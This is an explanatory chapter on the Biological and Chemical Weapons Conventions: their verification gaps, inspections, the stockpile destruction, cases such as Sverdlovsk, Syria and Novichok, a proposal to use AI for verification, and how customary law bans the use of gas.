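Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979. In May 1992, as president of Russia, he told a newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak. That year Russia also declared to the UN that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme from 1946, so the country was in breach of the Convention from the day the treaty took effect.

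### What inspections might have changed

Soviet leaders had biological weapons before 1972 and had decided to keep them, so the lack of inspections did not cause their programme. They also had warning of the consequences, since American officials suspected a violation by 1980. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States had secretly kept its own programme. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation. Inspections in the 1970s might have removed this excuse, but they probably would not have ended the programme.

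Routine inspections probably would not have produced proof. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what he had worked on. The British and American governments knew what to look for only because he had told them. In January 1991 experts from both countries visited four Biopreparat sites with Soviet consent. They found enormous production capacity and a chamber suited to testing explosive germ weapons, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. The visitors left convinced they had seen a weapons programme but could not prove it.

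An investigation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak would have avoided the dual-use problem, because the evidence that settled the case was a list of patients, a map and a weather report. A foreign team with access to the city in 1979 could probably have established within weeks what took until the early 1990s, but the Convention gave other states no right to send one. The lack of inspections therefore did more harm by allowing the Soviet government to keep lying after a visible accident than by allowing the programme to exist.

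Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to allow visits to each other's biological sites. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s. The US State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

The Convention failed against the Soviet Union, which could break out faster than other governments could detect the violation and respond. Stepnogorsk needed months to produce an arsenal, while other governments took well over a decade to get firm evidence of the programme. But most countries did not build such a programme. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, gives the Convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared.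 This is plausible, but some states may also have stayed away because germs are difficult to control on a battlefield.

### The verification protocol of 2001

The revelations of 1992 persuaded many governments that the Convention needed inspectors. From 1995 an Ad Hoc Group of the parties negotiated a legally binding protocol, and in spring 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new international organisation would have visited a random selection of them. The organisation could also have investigated a suspicious site or outbreak at a party's request.

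On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would not make violations easier to detect, since a cheating state would not declare its secret plant and could explain away anything visitors saw in a declared one. He also said that the visits would endanger the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Finally, the United States feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, because some developing countries wanted to use it to end restrictions on trade in biotechnology.

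Supporters of the draft, including the European Union, replied that nobody expected it to catch every violator. They argued that it would still have made cheating harder, because a state with declared sites would have had to keep its staff, records and equipment consistent with a false story for years while facing possible visits. In response to concerns about secrecy, they noted that the draft allowed hosts to cover equipment and restrict access, and that chemical companies already accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft also left decisions on exports to national governments.

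The United States called the protocol both too weak and too intrusive, which critics found odd. Both objections could be true, because a visitor to a vaccine factory might learn a valuable production method and nothing about a secret plant elsewhere. The American case against investigations was weaker, because Sverdlovsk had shown that a team on the spot can learn a great deal after an outbreak. The United States rejected this part of the draft along with the rest and did not offer a binding alternative. In December 2001 it proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the review conference then in session adjourned for a year. The parties have not negotiated a verification protocol since.

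### The present talks and the proposal to use AI

The Convention has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) but still has no independent inspection body. The parties are supposed to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their laboratories and outbreaks, but many do not submit them and nobody checks the ones that are submitted. A small Implementation Support Unit, which the parties agreed to set up in 2006, handles the paperwork.

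In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference created a working group to strengthen the Convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any one state can block its report. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026) reports that the draft proposes another group to develop concrete verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. Even if the parties adopt the report, they will have agreed only to further talks on verification.

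On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel saw the speech as a political opening after two decades of American reluctance, but doubted that AI alone could close the verification gap. He suggested more modest uses, such as searching public sources for signs of a hidden programme.

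The United States has given few details and submitted no working paper when the parties met in Geneva that December. At a lunchtime event on 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that AI could help states complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench observes that he mentioned verification only in his final paragraph, without connecting it to AI, and that the American speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep confidence in it.

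AI could help most with evidence like the Iraqi growth medium, where it might spot a pattern in millions of trade records that analysts would miss. It cannot find patterns in records that governments do not share, and it has no better access to a scientist's intentions than an inspector does. The United States and Germany seemed to accept part of this at another event they held in Geneva in August 2026. UNODA's programme described practical near-term uses of AI and further opportunities once the models had matured and more of the necessary data was available.

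The working group made slow progress that month. On the first day, 17 August, the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and several delegations reopened wording that they had accepted in informal talks. CBW Events reports that Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in earlier sessions. The chairman counted 90.6 per cent of the text as formally agreed by the second day, but delegates had not settled the role of consensus in any new bodies or the wording on economic sanctions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that states remained divided over controls on transferring biological materials and technology.

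The secretariat circulated a seventh revision of the draft on 27 August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group has five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to the review conference due in 2027. The passages agreed so far are provisional, and none of the parties has to stand by them unless they adopt the whole report.

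## The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans every stage and inspects

The Biological Weapons Convention committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Agreement took another twenty years, partly because the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors until 1987. By then Iraq's attacks on Iran had shown how little the Geneva Protocol protected a country that could not retaliate. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It now has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

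The convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, includes the inspectors. An Executive Council of 41 member states supervises the Secretariat, and all the parties meet in a conference every year.

### What Article I forbids

Under Article I, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer chemical weapons. The article also forbids using them, making "any military preparations" to use them, and helping anyone else to do what the convention prohibits. Because of the clause on preparations, even a state with no chemical weapons may not train its air force to drop an ally's sarin bombs, although it may train its crews to survive a gas attack. As in the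 Biological Weapons Convention, the article does not mention research or define where development begins.

The definition of a weapon again depends on purpose, and the permitted purposes include industry, medicine, policing and protection against gas. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine, but a single cylinder of it that an army has adapted for dropping from a helicopter is a chemical weapon.

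Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, so they may not reply to gas with gas. The United States had wanted to keep the right to retaliate, along with 2 per cent of its stockpile, until every state with chemical weapons had joined, but President George H. W. Bush gave up both demands in May 1991. The convention does not allow reservations to its articles, so states cannot keep a right to retaliate when they join, as many did when they joined the Geneva Protocol. The promise also covers civil wars and wars against states outside the treaty.

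In the earlier example, Belland kept gas so that Arvia would fear a gas attack in return. If Belland joins the convention, it gives up that deterrent and has to rely on other threats, such as sanctions or an attack with conventional weapons. It also has to believe that Arvia has no gas, so the convention needs inspectors, which the Protocol did not need.

### Declarations, schedules and routine inspections

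Verification begins with each government's own declarations. A new party must submit them within 30 days, according to the OPCW's treaty summary, *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The declarations must list the party's chemical weapons, where it keeps them, and any factory that has made them since 1946.

Inspectors then visit the stores and check the contents against the list. The Council approves an agreement for each site and a plan for destroying the weapons, and inspectors watch the destruction. The owner may not dump the weapons at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits. It must also destroy the factories or, with the other parties' permission, convert them to peaceful use.

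The second kind of declaration covers the civilian chemical industry, which handles many of the same substances as a weapons programme. The convention sorts these into three schedules. Schedule 1 lists the chemicals with the most military value and the fewest civilian uses, and Schedule 3 lists those that industry makes in bulk. The table gives the annual quantities at which a plant must report its work and those at which it becomes open to routine inspection.

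| Category | Examples | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard, ricin | 100 grams made for research or medicine; any amount made for protection | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, which incapacitates; thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard | 1 kg for BZ, 100 kg for two other toxic chemicals, 1 tonne for precursors | 10 kg, 1 tonne and 10 tonnes respectively |
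| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Products on no schedule | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. For the other categories, thresholds exempt small quantities from reporting and inspection. An ink maker that uses 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol a year need not report it. At 2 tonnes it must declare its plant, and at 12 tonnes it can expect inspections.

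The inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 or unscheduled one. They compare the company's records with the declaration, tour the production lines and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can also take samples. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2, 10 at Schedule 3 and 130 at other chemical plants.

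More than 4,000 of those other plants are large enough for inspection, so the average one would be inspected about once in thirty years. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. But in October 2026 its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that it might have to cut core activities because members, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

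The OPCW has never announced that a routine industry inspection uncovered a weapons programme. The inspections may have discouraged governments from diverting chemicals through civilian plants. Inspectors may also be looking in the wrong place, since a government that wants gas can make it at an undeclared military site.

### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

Any party may ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

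A state accused under the convention could have five days between learning which site will be inspected and letting inspectors inside, although the OPCW describes the principle of challenge inspections as "any time, anywhere". The state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands, then has up to 108 hours to let the inspectors inside the perimeter. They can monitor vehicles leaving the site while they wait. The team may stay for 84 hours, and the host may cover sensitive equipment and limit which rooms the team enters.

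As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection or a related procedure, an investigation of alleged use, since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No government appears to have requested either since then. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that in March 2026 France and other parties took a milder step under the same article by requesting clarification through the Council. The parties held a dialogue, overseen by the Council, about allegations of gas attacks in Sudan's civil war. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told the Council that he could not act on his own initiative and had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more.

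The risk of an inconclusive visit helps to explain this reluctance. Suppose Belland is 80 per cent sure that Arvia has a hidden gas store, and a team arriving five days after the notice would have a 40 per cent chance of finding proof if the store exists. The chance that the visit produces proof is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 per cent. If the team finds nothing, Belland should still think Arvia is probably cheating, since

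probability after a clean visit = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2) ≈ 71 per cent.

Arvia, however, can now point publicly to a clean report. Belland may also have to reveal how it learned about the store, and Arvia can respond by asking to inspect one of Belland's own military sites. Governments with good intelligence may reasonably prefer to press their case privately.

By May 2025, 51 parties had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies, although the convention requires both. These failings could delay a team, but they probably do not explain why nobody has requested a challenge inspection, because inspectors have managed to work in Syria, Ukraine, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany and Britain under special arrangements or at the host's invitation.

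Syria is the strongest case for arguing that governments should have used the procedure. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets after a gas attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law-journal article, argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. A request would have been more clearly lawful than air strikes, but the inspection might not have found much. OPCW fact-finders were already travelling to Douma with Syria's consent and still had to wait a week for access to the site. Syria had also found ways to frustrate the wide rights of access that the Council gave inspectors in 2013.

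### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The convention's main result is the destruction of the Cold War arsenals. Eight countries declared stockpiles: Russia, the United States, India, South Korea, Albania, Libya, Iraq and Syria. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. The OPCW has verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes in all, according to *OPCW missions and resilience* (2026), an article by Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment.

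Destroying the declared stocks took much longer than the negotiators had planned. The convention set a deadline of April 2007, ten years after it took effect, and allowed extensions of up to five years. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the last permitted date. Russia had started late and needed foreign money to build its plants. In the United States, people living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado opposed incinerators, and the army had to develop another method. Joanna Roper, the British representative, told the other parties in May 2023 that 99 per cent of the declared stocks had been destroyed (Roper, 2023, *UK National Statement to the Fifth Review Conference*). That October, she welcomed the completion of the work in her *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*.

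The other parties responded mildly to the delay. In December 2011, over Iran's objection, their conference told the late countries to publish target dates and report on progress, but did not declare them in violation. This was sensible because inspectors were watching the remaining thousands of tonnes and could see that neither country was preparing to use them, which made these weapons less dangerous than even a few tonnes held in secret.

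Japan must still clear the gas shells that its forces abandoned in China. By 31 January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, or 86 per cent, according to Arias.

### What Syria declared and what it hid

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, and killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by some counts. President Bashar al-Assad brought Syria into the convention three weeks later, under threat of American air strikes. Until then, no treaty had forbidden Syria to possess chemical weapons.

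Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. It shipped the chemicals abroad by June 2014, during its civil war, and other countries destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 facilities. No arms control body had previously disarmed a country so quickly in wartime.

Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the inspectors suspected this almost at once. In 2014 the OPCW formed a team to compare it with samples, documents and interviews. According to diplomats, samples from a military research site contained traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared there. The inspectors eventually recorded 26 unresolved issues, some involving potentially large quantities of agents and munitions. Syria amended its declaration repeatedly but explained little. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025), Arias described these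 years as a period of obstruction.

Investigators blamed the Syrian air force for using sarin again in two attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria had given up its declared stock three years earlier, so it must have hidden some sarin or made more. Another sarin attack killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Syrian helicopters had meanwhile been dropping cylinders of chlorine, which is not on any of the schedules because waterworks and factories everywhere depend on it.

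The response took far longer than detection. Russia's vetoes ended a joint UN and OPCW investigation in late 2017. In 2018 the parties gave the OPCW its own team to identify attackers in Syria, and that team reported on Ltamenah in April 2020. In July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the conference of the parties suspended some of its rights, including its vote. The suspension came four years after the attacks and did not reduce Assad's ability to carry out another.

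Inspectors learned much more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and archives, and the OPCW now believes that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared ones may have been involved in the programme. Mistakes still happened despite this cooperation. When inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, the cylinders were gone, reportedly to a local scrapyard a month earlier.

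In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment that it sent for analysis, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some were rockets of the type that had hit Ghouta.

This time verification followed the order the negotiators had intended. In June Syria declared the munitions, another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July the Council approved agreements for two storage sites and a destruction plan, and restored Syria's rights. In August inspectors checked the stock against the new declaration and watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described these steps to the Security Council in September (United Nations, *The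 situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

Syria's case remained open in late November 2026. Inspectors had found more suspected production equipment early that month, and Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that Syria wanted a timetable for finishing the work and ending the special measures against it.

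### Novichok and the poisoned individuals

Novichok is a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s, while their government was negotiating the ban. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, made the programme public in 1992. The drafters did not put the agents on the Convention's schedules, and Russia never declared them.

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. On 4 March 2018, someone smeared a Novichok agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner gave her a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Moscow denies responsibility. OPCW experts invited by Britain confirmed the identity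 of the substance.

The inspection system was never likely to find an amount of nerve agent that fits in a perfume bottle, even through a challenge inspection of a Russian laboratory. Its negotiators designed it to stop armies from building arsenals, which take tonnes of material and sizeable factories. A lethal dose of VX on the skin is about 10 milligrams, so the 100 grams that a laboratory may make for research each year without declaring it would amount to some 10,000 doses.

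The purpose-based definition already banned the Salisbury agent as a weapon, but the schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors look for. In November 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the lists. The following August Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill from a Novichok-type agent that the new entries did not cover. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. Epibatidine is a toxin from a South American frog, and chemists have also synthesized it in the search for painkillers. Arias described it as more toxic than VX. He said it made no difference whether the poison came from a frog or a laboratory, because the convention covers any toxic chemical used to kill.

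### Tear gas in Ukraine

Like the 1925 Geneva Protocol, the convention bans only the use of riot-control agents, such as the tear gas CS, as a method of warfare. Parties may make and hold them for police work. They must tell the OPCW which agents they hold, but not how much, so ten tonnes of CS in an army depot would not be a violation.

The negotiators had reasons to keep tear gas off the battlefield. Soldiers who see a cloud drifting towards them cannot tell whether it is CS or a nerve agent, and they may answer with something worse. Both sides tried irritants in 1914, before Germany turned to chlorine. Tear gas can also kill indirectly. According to Western intelligence findings reported by Reuters in 2025, Russian troops used it to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then shot them.

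Ukraine claims to have documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using tear gas and other toxic chemicals since 2022, according to HotNews.ro's *Zeci de țări cer Rusiei să nu mai folosească gaze lacrimogene*. LB.ua's *МЗС* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ukraine gave the other parties its full investigation of one attack, near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. OPCW-approved laboratories found CS, a tear gas, in samples from a trench at the site. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons itself. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Алешин, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy alleged Ukrainian forces had used chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 chemical, on two dates in 2026.

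The laboratory result shows that CS was in the trench, but does not by itself show who put it there. The OPCW's team for identifying attackers has a mandate only for Syria, and the parties would have to vote to extend it. Britain called for an extension in November, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, and 34 countries made a similar appeal. The conference also denied Russia a seat on the Council for the fourth consecutive time, with 46 votes for Russia, 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia.

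### What inspections caught and what only use revealed

Inspectors have not exposed a hidden arsenal while the government that hid it was still in power. They came closest in Syria, where sampling and interviews showed well before the sarin attacks of 2017 that the government's declaration was false, but inspectors could not find the weapons until Assad had gone. Libya joined the convention in 2004 under Muammar Gaddafi and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. After he was overthrown in 2011, the new government reported several hundred mustard-filled shells that he had kept back.

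The most serious violations came to light when chemical weapons were used. Syria's use of sarin proved that it still had the agent, and industry inspections could hardly have prevented the Novichok and chlorine attacks. In these cases the OPCW helped mainly by confirming what victims and their governments already suspected. This is still valuable because the OPCW can respond quickly. Iran had to wait for a special UN mission in 1984, before the OPCW existed, while Britain had an OPCW team in Salisbury within three weeks of the attack there.

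Inspections still matter. Under threat of bombing, Assad gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that his forces could otherwise have used during eleven more years of war, and none of his later gas attacks killed nearly as many people as Ghouta. Without inspectors, nobody could have counted what he surrendered. Nor would the United States or Russia have destroyed its arsenal on the other's word. The convention has made it hard to keep a large arsenal but has done much less to stop a government from hiding a small one.

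## Why bans on use bind every state and bans on possession bind only treaty parties

When sarin rockets hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus in August 2013, Syria had belonged to the Geneva Protocol for 45 years but had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also had a stockpile of chemical weapons, which a foreign ministry spokesman had all but admitted a year earlier when he said Syria would use them only against an attack from outside. Governments condemned the Ghouta attack at once, but lawyers had some difficulty identifying which rule Syria had broken.

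The stockpile itself was probably lawful, since no treaty that Syria had joined forbade it to make or keep gas.

The Ghouta attack was harder to classify. The parties to the 1925 Protocol are bound "as between themselves", and Syria was fighting its own citizens. Lorenzat (2018), in *The Current State of Customary International Law with regard to the Use*, concludes that none of the relevant weapons treaties applied. The one article of the 1949 Geneva Conventions that covers civil wars does not mention weapons. François Rebsamen, a French senator, said that Assad had violated the Protocol, and Zanders reports an understanding since 1989 that it covers internal wars, but its text suggests otherwise. Firing rockets into crowded suburbs was unlawful whatever they carried, but the ban on gas clearly bound Syria only if it was customary law.

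American officials appealed to the Convention anyway. President Obama said in early September that "governments representing 98% of the world's population" had passed a treaty forbidding chemical weapons, and his UN ambassador, Samantha Power, repeated the figure. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, objected in Opinio Juris' *Obama’s Bizarre New Theory of Customary International Law* that custom depends on how many states accept a rule, not on how many people live in them. He had no doubt that custom banned the use of gas, since 96 per cent of states had ratified the Convention. But he suspected a motive for counting people instead of states. If ratification by nearly all states makes a treaty customary, the United States might be bound by treaties it has refused to join, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Counting people avoids this, because Americans are about 5 per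 cent of humanity and no treaty without them could reach 98 per cent.

Heller acknowledged that Obama and Power might only have been making a political argument. Several readers thought they obviously were, and one pointed out that the OPCW's website used the same statistic. Heller's suspicion was therefore weak, but he was right about how customary international law works. He also noted that the Convention does not authorise anyone to bomb a violator.

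Syria deposited its accession to the Convention on 14 September and promised to apply it immediately, although the Convention formally took effect for Syria a month later. On 27 September the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which forbade Syria to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer chemical weapons. All UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The table shows how Syria's legal position changed.

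| Act | August 2013 | From mid-October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Making and keeping chemical weapons | Lawful, unless custom already forbade possession | Unlawful under the Convention and Resolution 2118 |
| Helping armed groups to get them | Unlawful under Security Council Resolution 1540 | Also unlawful under the Convention and Resolution 2118 |
| Using gas in a war with another party to the Protocol | Unlawful under the Protocol and custom | Also unlawful under the Convention and Resolution 2118 |
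| Using gas in a civil war | Unlawful under custom; the Protocol's reach is disputed | Also unlawful under the Convention and Resolution 2118 |

### How practice becomes law

The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". Lawyers therefore look at what states do and whether they do it because they believe the law requires it. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this practice has not become law because nobody believes it is legally required.

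The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that state practice must be "extensive and virtually uniform" to create a customary rule. In 1986 it added that compliance need not be perfect, as long as states generally treat departures from the rule as breaches. A state that objects persistently while a rule is forming is usually exempt from it, but an objection made later has no effect.

It is hard to prove that a prohibition has become customary law, because the relevant practice consists of not doing something. As Lorenzat points out, a state may refrain from using a weapon because it thinks this would be unlawful, or because it doesn't own the weapon, doesn't need it or fears the political consequences. Courts therefore rely heavily on what governments say, especially after someone breaks the supposed rule.

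The use of gas produces a lot of evidence about whether states accept a ban as law. An attack leaves casualties and contaminated soil, the victims protest, and the accused government has to answer. It nearly always denies the charge, as Iraq did in 1988 and Syria did after Ghouta. These denials strengthen the rule, because a government that believed it was entitled to use gas could say so. A stockpile in a bunker injures nobody, and a government that learns of it may stay silent to protect its sources. A country may also have no gas because it never wanted any, not because it thinks possession is illegal.

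The law of war also applies to individuals. A court can try the pilot who drops a gas bomb and the general who orders the attack. The resulting trials, army manuals and orders are evidence of what states accept. Keeping an arsenal is a government policy, carried out by thousands of people over decades, and international law has usually treated it as a matter between states.

Treaties can make custom harder to prove. One of Heller's readers observed that when a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention refrains from using gas, this shows only that it is keeping the Convention, so evidence of custom has to come from states outside the treaty. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, after the American jurist Richard Baxter. The more states join a treaty, the fewer remain whose behaviour could show that its rules bind everyone. The paradox largely doesn't affect the ban on using gas, because governments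 had been condemning gas attacks for decades before the Convention existed. It does affect the ban on possession, because before 1993 many states that condemned the use of gas openly kept stocks of it.

### The International Court of Justice on armaments

In the 1980s the United States armed rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's harbours. One of its complaints was that Nicaragua was building up its army. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice rejected this as a legal grievance because no rule limits the level of a sovereign state's armaments except rules that the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. The court held that this is true of all states.

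The law of war, by contrast, starts from the principle that an army's right to choose means of injuring the enemy is not unlimited, as stated in the 1907 Hague regulations on land warfare. Anyone arguing against the use of a weapon can rely on that principle, but to argue that a state may not possess a weapon, they must first show that the state accepted a limit. The Court's words "or otherwise" could cover acceptance through a public promise or a Security Council decision, which members accepted in advance by joining the UN. They could also cover custom, although custom can bind a state that merely stayed silent, and the Court's wording seems to require more than silence.

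In July 1996 the Court answered a question from the UN General Assembly about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found no treaty or custom that banned all use. They split seven to seven, with the president casting the deciding vote, in holding that using nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law but that they could not settle the question for a state whose survival was at stake.

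In the 1996 nuclear weapons case before the International Court of Justice, some governments argued that fifty years without a nuclear attack showed that states believed such attacks to be illegal. The Court did not accept this, because governments were deeply divided about what the restraint meant and several openly relied on nuclear deterrence. Others pointed to treaties that restrict making, testing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Court thought these treaties might foreshadow a ban on use but did not amount to one. By the same reasoning, a ban on using a weapon should not by itself be taken to forbid owning it.

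### From wars between states to civil wars

The customary rule on gas began as a rule for wars between states. Its best-known extension to civil wars came in a case that did not involve gas. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of abusing prisoners and civilians, argued that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could not try him for war crimes committed in an internal conflict. The tribunal's Appeals Chamber rejected this argument in October 1995, reasoning that what is inhumane in international wars "cannot but be inhumane and inadmissible in civil strife". It used chemical weapons as an example. Britain and other governments had condemned Iraq for gassing its Kurdish population in 1988, and Iraq had denied the charge while agreeing to respect the rules. The judges found a general consensus that the ban also applied in civil wars. They added that only the essence of the international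 rules, not every detail, applies in such wars.

Lorenzat agrees with the result but thinks the tribunal reached it too quickly, in about five paragraphs. She has similar doubts about the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary humanitarian law, which lists the ban on using chemical weapons as Rule 74 and applies it to every kind of armed conflict. Critics, including the US government, complained that the study relied too much on military manuals and UN resolutions and too little on what states do. Rule 74 also does not define a chemical weapon.

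Lorenzat re-examined the record, some of which is ambiguous. In May 1988, two months after Halabja, the Security Council condemned the use of gas between Iran and Iraq but did not mention attacks on Iraqi citizens. In December 2013 the General Assembly condemned chemical weapons use in Syria by 127 votes to 13, with 47 abstentions. Governments that withheld their support complained that the text was politicised or selective, not that gas was lawful. The best evidence is Resolution 2118, which the Security Council adopted unanimously, with the support of Russia, Syria's main ally. It recalled that Syria had joined the Geneva Protocol, although the war was internal.

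She concludes that the ban on use became customary law for civil wars by the time of the Chemical Weapons Convention at the latest. It covers the gases and similar substances named in the Geneva Protocol, but not every chemical on the Convention's schedules. Her conclusion is persuasive, although it rests more on statements than on conduct. She counts only one documented use in a civil war between 1900 and the Syrian war, excluding colonial wars such as Spain's in Morocco.

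The ICRC's *1993 chemical weapons convention* states that the customary ban on using chemical weapons binds armed groups as well as states. Fortin (2016), in *Prohibition prescrite au sous-paragraphe B de l'article premier de la Convention*, argues that custom now also forbids chemical attacks outside armed conflict. In February 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. The United States concluded that North Korea was responsible. If so, Fortin's rule would be the most direct basis for calling the attack an illegal use of chemical weapons, because North Korea is not party to the Convention and the attack took place outside armed conflict.

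### A crime of "employing"

The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. Its original list of war crimes included using poison, asphyxiating or poisonous gases, and bullets that expand in the body, but only in wars between states. In 2010, at a conference in Kampala, the parties extended these crimes to civil wars. In 2017 they added three more crimes for both kinds of war: using biological weapons, weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, and lasers designed to blind. The Assembly of States Parties' *Resolution on amendments to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2017) begins the definition of each new crime with the word "employing" and requires prosecutors to prove that the accused used the weapon in connection with an armed conflict.

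A minister who orders a factory to fill bombs with anthrax in peacetime commits no crime under the Rome Statute. If someone later drops the bombs, the minister may be guilty as an accomplice. Dutch courts applied similar reasoning to Frans van Anraat, a businessman who had sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas. They convicted him of complicity in war crimes because Iraq had used the gas. There would have been no war crime for him to assist if Iraq had only stored it. The Chemical Weapons Convention fills part of this gap by requiring each party to make it a crime for its own people to make or possess chemical weapons, but national courts try those cases.

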